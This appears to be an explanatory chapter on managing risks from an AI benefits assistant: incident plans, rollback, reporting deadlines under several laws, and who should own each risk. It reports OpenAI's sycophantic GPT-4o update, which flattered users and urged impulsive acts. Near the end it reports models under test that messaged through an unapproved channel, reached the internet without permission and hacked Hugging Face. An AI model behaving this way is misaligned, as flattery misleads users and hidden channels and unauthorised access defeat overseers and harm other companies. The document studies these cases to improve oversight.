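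The number of people an error reaches is the number exposed each day multiplied by the days it lasts. Suppose someone types a wrong deadline into the checked table, and every answer about appeals repeats it. The assistant gets 10,000 questions about appeals a year, or about 27 a day. In 30 days, about 820 people would get the wrong date. Correcting the error within two days would reduce that to about 55. If 5% of those who get the wrong date act on it, the number of claimants harmed falls from about 41 to three.

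### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and expands it only if the results are good. Suppose an update makes 10% of the assistant's answers wrong and the firm takes two weeks to notice. Claimants would get about 770 wrong answers in that time if every question went to the new version, but about 38 if only 5% did.

A small first stage also provides less evidence. The new version would answer about 380 questions in those two weeks, so a fault that affects one answer in 1,000 would have only a one-in-three chance of appearing. The firm therefore has to keep checking after the full release. It should choose the first users at random, because starting with people whose cases are simple would make the update look safer than it is.

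### Capping permissions and spending

A cap sets a maximum loss in advance, even for a failure nobody predicted. Suppose the council later lets the assistant approve emergency payments of up to £100 each and £2,000 a day. If the assistant malfunctions for a whole weekend, it can wrongly pay out at most £4,000. The firm should also cap its spending with the model company, since a software fault that repeatedly sends the same question can run up a large bill overnight.

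Some actions need a delay instead of a cap. If a claimant asks the assistant to withdraw her claim, the software could wait 48 hours and tell her how to cancel the withdrawal. She could then correct a mistake by phone without losing her place in the queue.

These limits protect the council's money better than they protect claimants. A daily limit on payments does not help someone the assistant wrongly refuses, and could delay a payment to someone who qualifies.

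### Setting alarm levels

The firm has to notice a failure before it can shorten it. Each morning it could test the assistant on 200 questions drawn at random from a large bank with known answers. At the current error rate of 1%, about two answers would be wrong on a typical day.

If the alarm goes off at four wrong answers, chance alone will trigger it about once a week, and staff will soon ignore it. An alarm set at seven will go off by chance only once or twice a year. If a bad update raised the error rate to 5%, that alarm would still catch it on the first morning almost nine times in ten.

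Each alarm level should lead to a specific action, such as sending all questions on the affected benefit to staff. Otherwise the alarm may lead only to a meeting. The firm needs a second signal, such as three complaints about the same benefit in a day, because its test bank will not cover everything claimants ask.

### Rollback and shutdown

A rollback replaces a faulty version with the last one that worked. The firm can roll back only if it has kept the earlier rule library and instructions, and the model company still offers the earlier model.

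Rollback doesn't help when the facts have changed. If a new law shortens the appeal period, last month's version will give the old date too. The firm then has to stop the assistant from answering questions on that subject, or switch it off entirely, until it has corrected the table. The assistant handles about 550 questions a day, so the council needs to know beforehand how many of them its phone staff could take.

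### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

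Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI weighed these results against its testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial limited exposure, as a staged release should, but its results were falsely reassuring because people tend to like flattery.

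OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored feedback and internal data over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The first fix came about three days after the rollout began, and the rollback finished about two days after that.

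That is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week. The company's two accounts don't estimate how many of them acted on bad advice, or mention any attempt to contact them. The rollback stopped the flattering answers, but it would not have restored the job of anyone who had already resigned in anger with the chatbot's encouragement.

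OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

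The episode drew more attention after the *New York Times* reported on people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". That report prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on AI sycophancy and OpenAI. OpenAI appears to have kept at least one promise, since its August 2025 safety report for GPT-5 included sycophancy test results. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, restored it for paying users within days because so many people objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

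### What an incident plan must settle

An incident plan records decisions that people would otherwise have to make in a hurry. It first sets out which events count as incidents and who can act on them, including at weekends. OpenAI made its first fix late on a Sunday night, and a five-person firm can do the same only if someone is on call.

The plan should also state which version to restore and how long restoring it takes. The firm should rehearse the restoration at a quiet time and measure how long it takes, because it may discover that nobody has the password or that the old version no longer runs.

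Someone should save a copy of the faulty version and its logs before anyone changes the system. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, explains that evidence of what led to an incident is often scattered and may have been overwritten by the time a company learns of the harm. EU rules for high-risk systems will also prohibit a provider from changing a system during its investigation in ways that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it first informs the authorities. With a saved copy, the company can correct the live assistant and still find out what happened.

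The plan needs contact details for the council and the model company, a draft message to claimants, and a rule for restarting the service. The person under most pressure to get the assistant back online should not be the one who approves the restart.

### Correcting answers and compensating claimants

Correcting the table helps future claimants, but someone still has to tell people who already have the wrong date. The council can post a notice on its website, though few of them will see it. The assistant could offer to take a phone number and use it only to send corrections. Giving a number has to be optional and the messages discreet, because a text about a benefit claim could put a woman in danger if her partner reads it.

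A correction notice should include the wrong statement, the correct one, what the claimant needs to do, and the deadline. A claimant who reads only "We have updated our guidance" would not learn that she has nine days left to appeal.

Suppose each of the 100 affected claimants loses £100 a week until she learns of the mistake. If she learns of it after one week instead of four, she loses £100 instead of £400. Fast correction would reduce the total yearly loss from £40,000 to £10,000.

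This assumes that every loss builds up gradually. Suppose instead that 90 claimants lose £300 each over several weeks, and ten lose £1,300 each because they miss a deadline. The total is still £40,000. If fast correction prevents three-quarters of the gradual losses but comes too late to help those who miss the deadline, the total falls only to £19,750. To reach £10,000, the council would also have to reverse three-quarters of the larger losses, for example by accepting late appeals where the law allows it.

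Claimants therefore need a way to complain to a person who can reopen their case. The assistant should give each claimant a copy of its answer with a reference number, so she can prove what it told her. The council should first try to put her in the position she would have been in, by accepting the appeal or backdating the payment. It can then compensate her for costs such as bank charges and late-rent fees.

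Many affected people won't complain, including those who believe the assistant when it wrongly says they don't qualify. When the firm finds an error, it should search its logs for everyone who received the same answer and offer the same remedy to anyone the council can reach.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

An incident report can prevent harm at other organisations whose systems have the same fault. If the firm supplies 12 councils from one table of deadlines, a report from one council can protect claimants in the other 11. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of the EU's reporting rules.

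| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
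| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after becoming aware | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" (15 days under the voluntary code) | Under the code, 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | In force |

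California's deadlines come from the law as of May 2026, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, and may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI made this request in August, after its models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover that incident.

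New York's deadlines come from the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that such state rules conflict with the Trump administration's efforts to promote a single federal law. New York opened its online portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has also enacted incident reporting rules for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

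New York's definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so this law would not require a developer to report a stolen model, even a dangerous one, until someone was hurt. The GPT-4o update would probably not have counted either, unless someone had shown that it caused death or injury through loss of control.

Both states also exempt incident reports from public records law. Officials may share the reports with other parts of government, and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Attackers could use a published report to learn how to repeat an incident, which is a reason to keep reports confidential. But another developer whose system has the same fault could wait a year to read about it, unless officials or the affected company warn it sooner.

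Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's July 2026 amendment left the Article 73 deadlines unchanged. A provider may send an incomplete report first and must then investigate and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

The Article 73 reporting duty appears to start at the same time as the postponed high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the amendment, does not mention Article 73 in its provision on dates, but Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the same dates for the duty and the rules.

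Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to send updates on an incident at least every four weeks until they resolve it, and a final report within 60 days after that. The code, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also calls for any relevant data on near misses, meaning situations that could have become serious incidents. Near-miss data may be the most useful for preventing harm, since it can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

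None of these laws currently requires the five-person firm to report a wrong appeal deadline. It should still tell its other customers the same day, and tell the model company if the model caused the error.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

Correcting a problem quickly can't replace preventing it when the harm is permanent. Nobody can reverse a death or a disabling injury. Once someone has copied a stolen model, or learned from a chatbot how to make a weapon, the developer has no reliable way to take back the model or the knowledge. Deleting a private conversation doesn't erase what an abusive partner learned by reading it.

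Other losses are reversible in theory but often not in practice. A council can repay missing rent money, but it can't return a family to a flat where another tenant now lives. A missed appeal deadline may be final if the law allows no exceptions, and a late payment doesn't undo a month without food or heating.

The firm should mark these harms in its register and rely on the stronger preventive measures for them, such as leaving a function out or requiring human approval. If a claimant writes that she will be evicted tomorrow, the assistant should connect her to staff immediately, or give her an emergency number if the office is closed.

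## Deciding who is best placed to act on a risk

The firm can make the assistant connect a claimant facing eviction to council staff, but only the council can make sure someone answers. Many risks in the register involve several organisations, so the team needs to work out which it can deal with itself and who should deal with the rest.

### Consequence scanning

The UK think tank Doteveryone devised a workshop called consequence scanning that helps with this. *Consequence Scanning* recommends holding a session when a team first thinks of a product, when it plans the work and when it creates each feature. Participants answer three questions: what intended and unintended consequences the product could have, which positive ones they want to focus on, and which they want to mitigate. Unintended consequences can be good. For example, the council might learn from the assistant's logs that one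 of its standard letters confuses almost everyone who receives it.

In Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure*, participants start by writing down ideas alone. They then group similar ideas, add new ones after reading everyone else's, and sort the results into "act", "influence" and "monitor", according to how much control the team has over each risk. Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019) defines these categories by what the people in the room can do, directly or through their contacts. The session ends with a vote on priorities and a discussion in which the team assigns responsibilities.

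The benefits team might sort four of its risks as follows, with invented names for the risk owners. A risk owner is the named person with the duty and authority to make sure that somebody deals with a risk.

| Risk | Category for the firm | Risk owner | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells a carer that she can't claim when she can | Act | Maya, the firm's lead developer | Tests it on a charity's old cases and delays the release if it fails |
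| Nobody answers when the assistant refers a claimant to the phone line | Influence | Owen, the council's head of customer service | Counts unanswered calls each week and changes the staff rota |
| The model company changes its model and the answers get worse | Influence | Ravi, the firm's technical manager | Asks for advance notice, runs daily tests and can switch the assistant off |
| Unemployment rises and twice as many people ask for help | Monitor | Leila, the council's benefits manager | Checks claim figures monthly and decides when to hire temporary staff |

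The firm can't change the council's rota, so it makes sense for Owen to own the second risk, but he has to agree to this. If the firm simply enters his name in its own register, he may never find out. Someone at the firm should also have the job of asking him for the weekly figures.

Risks in the "monitor" category can easily end up with no owner. In Salesforce's version of the method, described in *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop*, participants vote on and assign only the consequences they can act on or influence. But Sam Brown, who created the method at Doteveryone, describes monitoring as taking responsibility to learn more, according to Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning*. For the benefits assistant, this means Leila has to look at the claim figures even though she can't change the economy.

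A risk's category also depends on who attends the session. If Owen comes, the group can fix the phone line, so that risk moves from "influence" to "act". If only the firm's five developers attended, much more of the harm would be outside the group's control. Digital Catapult suggests inviting people from customer service, sales, security and policy. mySociety's *What is consequence scanning?* recommends including both the people who use a service and the officials who run it.

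mySociety, which builds online reporting services for councils, used the method when it extended one of them to cover noise and antisocial behaviour. It found that sessions held before a team has defined the product's scope produce very general consequences. This conflicts with Doteveryone's advice to start at the first idea. A team could reasonably do both, using an early session to ask whether to build the product at all and a later one to look for specific faults.

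None of these descriptions includes evidence that products designed with consequence scanning cause less harm. But the method takes little time (Brown recommends an hour at most) and is still in use. The Open Data Institute's online tool, *Consequence and Risk Evaluation (CARE)*, takes teams through a session and produces a risk register.

### Five rules that can disagree

Consequence scanning shows a team what it can do about a risk, but not whether the team should be the one to act. When people argue about who should act, they usually use one of five rules: responsibility falls on whoever created the risk, knows most about it, can reduce it most cheaply, profits from the activity, or promised to deal with it.

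Often all five point to the same organisation. In the following case they don't.

Suppose the model company updates its model, and the assistant's error rate on questions in Somali rises from 2% to 12%. Claimants ask 4,000 of these questions a year, so they get 400 more wrong answers. If 5% of those lead someone to lose £400, the update costs claimants £8,000 a year.

Somali-speaking advisers at a local charity notice the problem first. The firm promised in its brochure that the assistant works in 30 languages. The council already employs a Somali interpreter, who could take over these questions for an extra £2,000 a year. The firm could build its own check for £15,000, and the model company could retrain the model for £200,000.

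| Who should act | In this case | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever created the risk | The model company | It may not know about the errors |
| Whoever knows most about it | The charity | It can't change the assistant |
| Whoever can reduce it most cheaply | The council | It didn't cause the errors |
| Whoever profits | The firm, or the council if savings on staff count | People disagree about what counts as profit |
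| Whoever promised | The firm | It can't retrain the model |

Making the creator of a risk responsible seems fair and gives companies a reason to avoid creating risks, but some risks have no single creator. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that some arise only when technologies from different suppliers interact. The new model might handle ordinary Somali well and fail only when it translates from the firm's English rule library.

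Making organisations responsible for the risks they know about gives them a reason not to find out about risks. The charity might even stop reporting errors if each report brought it more unpaid work.

Lawyers and economists call whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for lawmakers, includes this among seven factors to consider when designing a law on AI. Having the least-cost avoider act is attractive because society spends less to prevent the same harm. In this case, the council would spend £2,000 to prevent up to £8,000 of losses, whereas the firm's check would cost more than it saved.

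The answer changes if the model's other customers count too. Suppose 200 organisations use the model and each would have to pay £2,000 a year for an interpreter. Together they would pay £400,000 a year, twice the one-off cost of retraining the model. The model company is therefore the least-cost avoider for all the organisations' claimants taken together, although the council still is for its own.

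Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that measures aimed further up the supply chain are less precise. The model company's cheapest way to stop the errors might be to block Somali entirely, which would also remove the 88% of answers that are correct.

Profit is a better guide to who can afford a measure than to who can carry it out. Promises are the clearest ground, and they matter because people rely on them. The council might have kept more interpreters if the brochure hadn't mentioned 30 languages. But if only promises counted, a powerful supplier could avoid responsibility by never making any.

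### The Berkeley rule

The best starting point is probably the rule that whoever has, or could develop, the information or capability to act on a risk should act on it. This rule already gave the firm the job of testing the model on benefit questions. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, treats the rule as a minimum expectation and applies it throughout.

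The rule applies to each task separately, so several organisations can have work to do on the same risk. Model developers should carry out tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, and tell their customers about the model's limits. Companies that build on the model should assess risks in their own setting, ask for any information they lack, and report serious faults to the model developer. A company that trains the model further should also consider the advice for model developers, because further training can give a model new capabilities.

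In the Somali case, the firm would test the assistant's Somali answers and report the errors to the model company. Meanwhile, the council would send Somali questions to its interpreter. The model company would investigate, warn its other customers and decide whether to retrain. All three can start without first agreeing on who was at fault.

The rule partly solves the problem of deliberate ignorance, because it also covers capability that an organisation could develop. A firm that could easily pay a Somali speaker for a few days is still responsible for testing its Somali answers, even if it has chosen not to hire one. But the guide is voluntary, and people can easily disagree about what is "sufficient for constructive action".

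Sharing responsibility among several organisations also lets each one wait for another to act, so the register should still name one owner and a date for each task.

Barrett and colleagues' rule is about who should act, which is a separate question from who should pay. The council's interpreter can help claimants tomorrow, and the firm can reimburse the council because of its promise, or recover the money from the model company whose update caused the errors. Leaving claimants with wrong answers until the three had agreed on who pays would be a mistake.

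### The views of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on who should be responsible for dealing with 24 types of AI risk, including false information, fraud, discrimination and AI-enabled weapons. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's, and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

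Participants rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should lead the work on a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (how much it contributes to the harm).

Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 or 5 for most of them. People affected by AI systems received 2 or 3 for most risks, although participants considered them highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of them. One participant argued that these people lack the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible could make the harm worse.

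This is another reason not to rely on warnings such as "always verify important dates". Participants also favoured acting early in the supply chain, where one measure can protect many people. The figures for 200 customers in the Somali case support this.

However, the survey can't show which of the five rules is right. Saeri and colleagues asked for one overall rating, so a 5 might mean that a developer caused a risk, could reduce it, or had a duty to reduce it. They acknowledge this and add that much of the disagreement about responsibility was over values. More data would not settle whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers build.

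The panel also wasn't a random sample. Some participants nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. They rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each risk. They agreed most about who was primarily responsible and less about who was moderately responsible. Many disputes between a small firm and its customer are likely to be about moderate responsibility.

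### When a company limits its own view

All these rules assume that an organisation's knowledge and control are fixed. Critics object that companies often choose how much they know and control. A company decides how to divide up its work, whom its engineers talk to and what information it collects, and it may later describe the resulting limits as outside its control.

In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Participants generally accepted that AI could cause harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job, usually someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

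One participant working near the start of the supply chain compared the job to making equipment that makes pipes. If a buyer used the equipment to make gun barrels, the participant said, "I don't know how I stop" the harm. An engineer who built translation demonstrations thought checking for bias was up to the client who deployed the system.

Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. An engineer can use a part without understanding how it works, and can build one without knowing where it will be used. This makes large systems possible, but it also lets people treat the harm a system causes as the responsibility of those who work on other parts.

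Some of the ignorance was clearly by choice. The technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence clients said program managers acted as a "buffer" between engineers and users. He sometimes got drawn into conversations with customers, and the company was changing its process to prevent that. He agreed with the change because he didn't consider such conversations part of his job.

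Another company offered two versions of its software, built on similar technology. Anyone could download the open-source version anonymously, but the other required an email address. A participant preferred the second arrangement because it let the company know its customers and contact them. If it found a fault, the company could warn only the users who had given an email address.

A company can also make misuse harder even when it can't prevent it. One team that offered software for detecting faces in images removed components that would have made it easy to identify whose faces they were. Skilled users could still build that function themselves, but with more work. Widder and Nafus argue that developers should consider what they make easier or harder, rather than asking only whether they have full control.

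OpenAI disclaimed responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who labelled disturbing text for ChatGPT, on the grounds that it had outsourced the work. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) compares this with Nike's early response to criticism of the factories that made its shoes. Both companies had chosen to use a subcontractor.

There are good reasons to divide up work, though. A five-person firm can't inspect its model supplier's training data, interview every claimant and study the council's phone system. Working more closely with users can also be very slow. Widder and Nafus describe a US health project whose researchers met community health workers weekly for 19 months, then every two weeks for another six months, to create one patient intake form. This may well have improved the form, but few software firms could afford to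 work this way.

The interviews only show how 27 people, all but one of them men, talked about their responsibilities before ChatGPT came out. They don't establish how often this attitude leads to harm, or whether engineers who know more about their customers build safer products.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to find out where a failure occurred or who could fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and identifies nine kinds of condition under which accountability for AI can't be achieved, including responsibility spread across teams or companies. That seems too pessimistic for many ordinary cases, such as the phone line, where the council and the firm could divide responsibility in one meeting.

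*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* defends organisations at the end of the supply chain, which may not know about a risk because suppliers keep information confidential. It proposes allocating responsibility according to each organisation's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while leaving the main responsibility with the organisation that uses the AI system. This fits the benefits example well, because the council can't manage a weakness in Somali that the model company found in testing but didn't disclose.

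When a company says that a risk is outside its control, it helps to ask who set the limit and how hard it would be to change. For example, a firm that uses another company's model to answer benefit claimants' questions can't realistically change how the legislature writes benefit law. It may also be unable to stop the model company from updating the model, but it could have chosen a supplier that keeps old versions available. If the firm doesn't know how claimants use the answers because it deletes all its logs, it created that limit itself. Deleting the logs may still be a good decision, because they contain private information about people's money and health. The firm could then keep only a count of how often claimants report a wrong answer.

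### Risks that no single company controls

Some limits are harder to change because competitors impose them on one another. Suppose two firms sell AI benefits assistants to councils. Each can test a new version for three months or launch it immediately. The table shows invented figures for one firm's yearly profit.

| | Rival tests | Rival launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | £80,000 | £30,000 |
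| Firm launches at once | £110,000 | £60,000 |

Each firm earns more by launching at once, whatever its rival does, so both launch early. Early faults then put councils off buying, and each firm earns £60,000 instead of the £80,000 it could have earned if both had tested first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. The table leaves out claimants, who would lose money because of the untested versions even if both firms were happy with the result.

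Companies that develop the most capable models describe a similar problem with much higher stakes. Participants in the survey by Saeri and colleagues ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks. On average, they estimated about a 17% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years, or 7% if companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The researchers caution that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, so these estimates are better evidence of concern than of the actual odds.

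In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

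The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its escaped AI agents had hacked Hugging Face and at least one other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists this among the events leading up to the letter, along with Anthropic's call in June for a way to coordinate a global pause. In a response to the letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that the company hopes to contribute to government-led work.

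The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They are well placed to know about that pressure, although companies can also use competition to excuse decisions they would have made anyway. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can still test its own model for longer, but it bears the disadvantage alone while its competitors' customers and the public share the benefit.

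If the companies agree to slow down, they risk breaking competition law. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions, and they cite the July letter as a sign that coordination had begun earlier.

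The plaintiffs accept that any company may decide to slow down by itself. They object to competitors agreeing to slow down, and argue that competition makes each company answer for its own conduct. The objection is serious because an agreement described as a safety measure could also protect established companies from faster rivals or excuse them from improving their products. But it doesn't solve the problem the letter describes: a company acting alone may lose business to one that takes less care.

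The lawsuit doesn't establish that there was an agreement. The public statements of support on the same day could reflect a deal or simply three executives responding to a rival's essay. Amodei had anticipated the legal difficulty and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated such discussions or at least made them possible.

Both sides leave room for the government to act. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't oppose the companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency to develop AI regulation. A rule that applied to every developer in a country would remove the advantage of being less careful than domestic competitors. Developers elsewhere could still move faster, so a national rule might have to be part of an international agreement.

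A developer under competitive pressure can still keep its own safeguards, tell regulators what it knows and support a common rule. In consequence scanning, competitive pressure would therefore belong under "influence", with a named person responsible for trying to influence it.

The market for benefits assistants has a simpler solution, because the buyer can set the same rule for every bidder. If the council requires them all to pass a test of 3,000 benefit questions before launch, a firm that spends three months testing no longer loses the contract to one that skips testing.

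## When the risk belongs to another part of the company

A council can insist on a test before launch, but someone at the firm still has to schedule time for it. The five developers who build the assistant don't control the firm's calendar, servers or contracts, so they will often see risks that only colleagues in other departments can fix.

Suppose the firm's infrastructure team deletes the assistant's logs after seven days to save on storage. If a wrong appeal deadline stays in the table for 30 days, about 820 people receive it, but the logs cover only the last 190 or so. Keeping the logs longer would cost £3,000 a year. The infrastructure team would have to pay this from its own budget, although the change would benefit claimants it never deals with.

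A salesperson has also promised the council answers about appeals, and earns a commission once the council signs. The managing director has announced a launch on 1 March, though the developers need until April to finish testing. All of them are doing the jobs the firm gave them, but the firm has made nobody responsible for the resulting risk to claimants.

This is easier in one way than a dispute with a supplier, because everyone involved works for the managing director, who could settle all three problems quickly. The developers have to report the risks to the managing director before the launch, in a form that requires a decision.

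### An owner who can act

If the firm makes Maya, its lead developer, the owner of the log problem, the register will look complete, but she can't change the deletion setting or spend £3,000. The head of infrastructure would be a better owner, provided the managing director adds the money to that department's budget. When a risk involves two departments, the owner should be the most junior manager with authority over both.

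In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) proposes a similar chain of responsibility for AI companies, from the managers of individual products or research projects up to the executive in charge of product development or research. Schuett advises against splitting the top responsibility between executives, because this can dilute it.

The person who should take over a risk also has to know that they are being asked to. If Maya mentions the logs in a meeting, she may think she has passed the problem on, while the head of infrastructure thinks he has heard a complaint. A written hand-over avoids this. It should describe the harm, the evidence, the proposed measure and its cost. The head of infrastructure has to accept or refuse responsibility in writing, and Maya remains responsible for the risk until he accepts.

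If he refuses, he has to give a reason, and the matter goes to the managing director. He may well be right to refuse, for example if the firm has promised the council that it will delete claimants' conversations within a week. The managing director can then weigh privacy against the ability to correct errors, and might decide to keep only the dates the assistant gave and the phone numbers of people who asked for corrections.

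Each hand-over needs a deadline, after which an unanswered risk moves up to the next manager. If three levels of manager each have five working days, a risk can take three weeks to reach the top. If the assistant gives out a wrong appeal deadline throughout those weeks, about 575 people will receive it and about 29 will act on it. Five days may be fine for a storage budget, but when claimants are already receiving an error, any employee should be able to report it directly to the managing director.

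Reorganisations can leave risks without an owner. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news story, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. After a change like this, every open risk needs a new hand-over, because the register will otherwise keep listing an owner whose job no longer exists.

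### Authority to stop a release

The launch date may arrive before a warning about a risk reaches senior managers. Someone therefore needs the power to stop a release without first persuading everyone else, and that person shouldn't lose a bonus if the launch is late. At the firm, this could be Ravi, the technical manager, who can already switch the assistant off.

Suppose a month's delay for testing would cost the firm £10,000, and launching without testing carries a 20% chance of a fault that costs claimants £80,000. The expected loss from launching is £16,000, so waiting is worthwhile overall. But claimants would bear that loss, so a manager who looks only at the firm's accounts would launch.

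The managing director may still overrule Ravi, but should then record and sign the reason so that the register shows who accepted the risk on claimants' behalf.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier.

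| Date in 2026 | Signal or event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July security response did not know about the channel |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
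| 5 July | After an outage, responders found a serious compromise of an internal service | They took the service offline and repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11 to 13 July | The models broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI was unaware of it |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 21 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests, found the connection, told Hugging Face and then the public |

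The responders on 27 June had also linked the activity to the unapproved message channel. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware that the channel existed or that the messages were important. At least two groups in the company therefore had information that the people deciding how to respond to the compromise lacked. Those people dealt with the security fault they could see, and the tests restarted four days before the break-in.

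A written handover in May might have changed this, because it would have required someone responsible for security to accept or refuse the problem. It would probably not have helped on 27 June, when staff received an alarm, investigated it and decided to let the test run.

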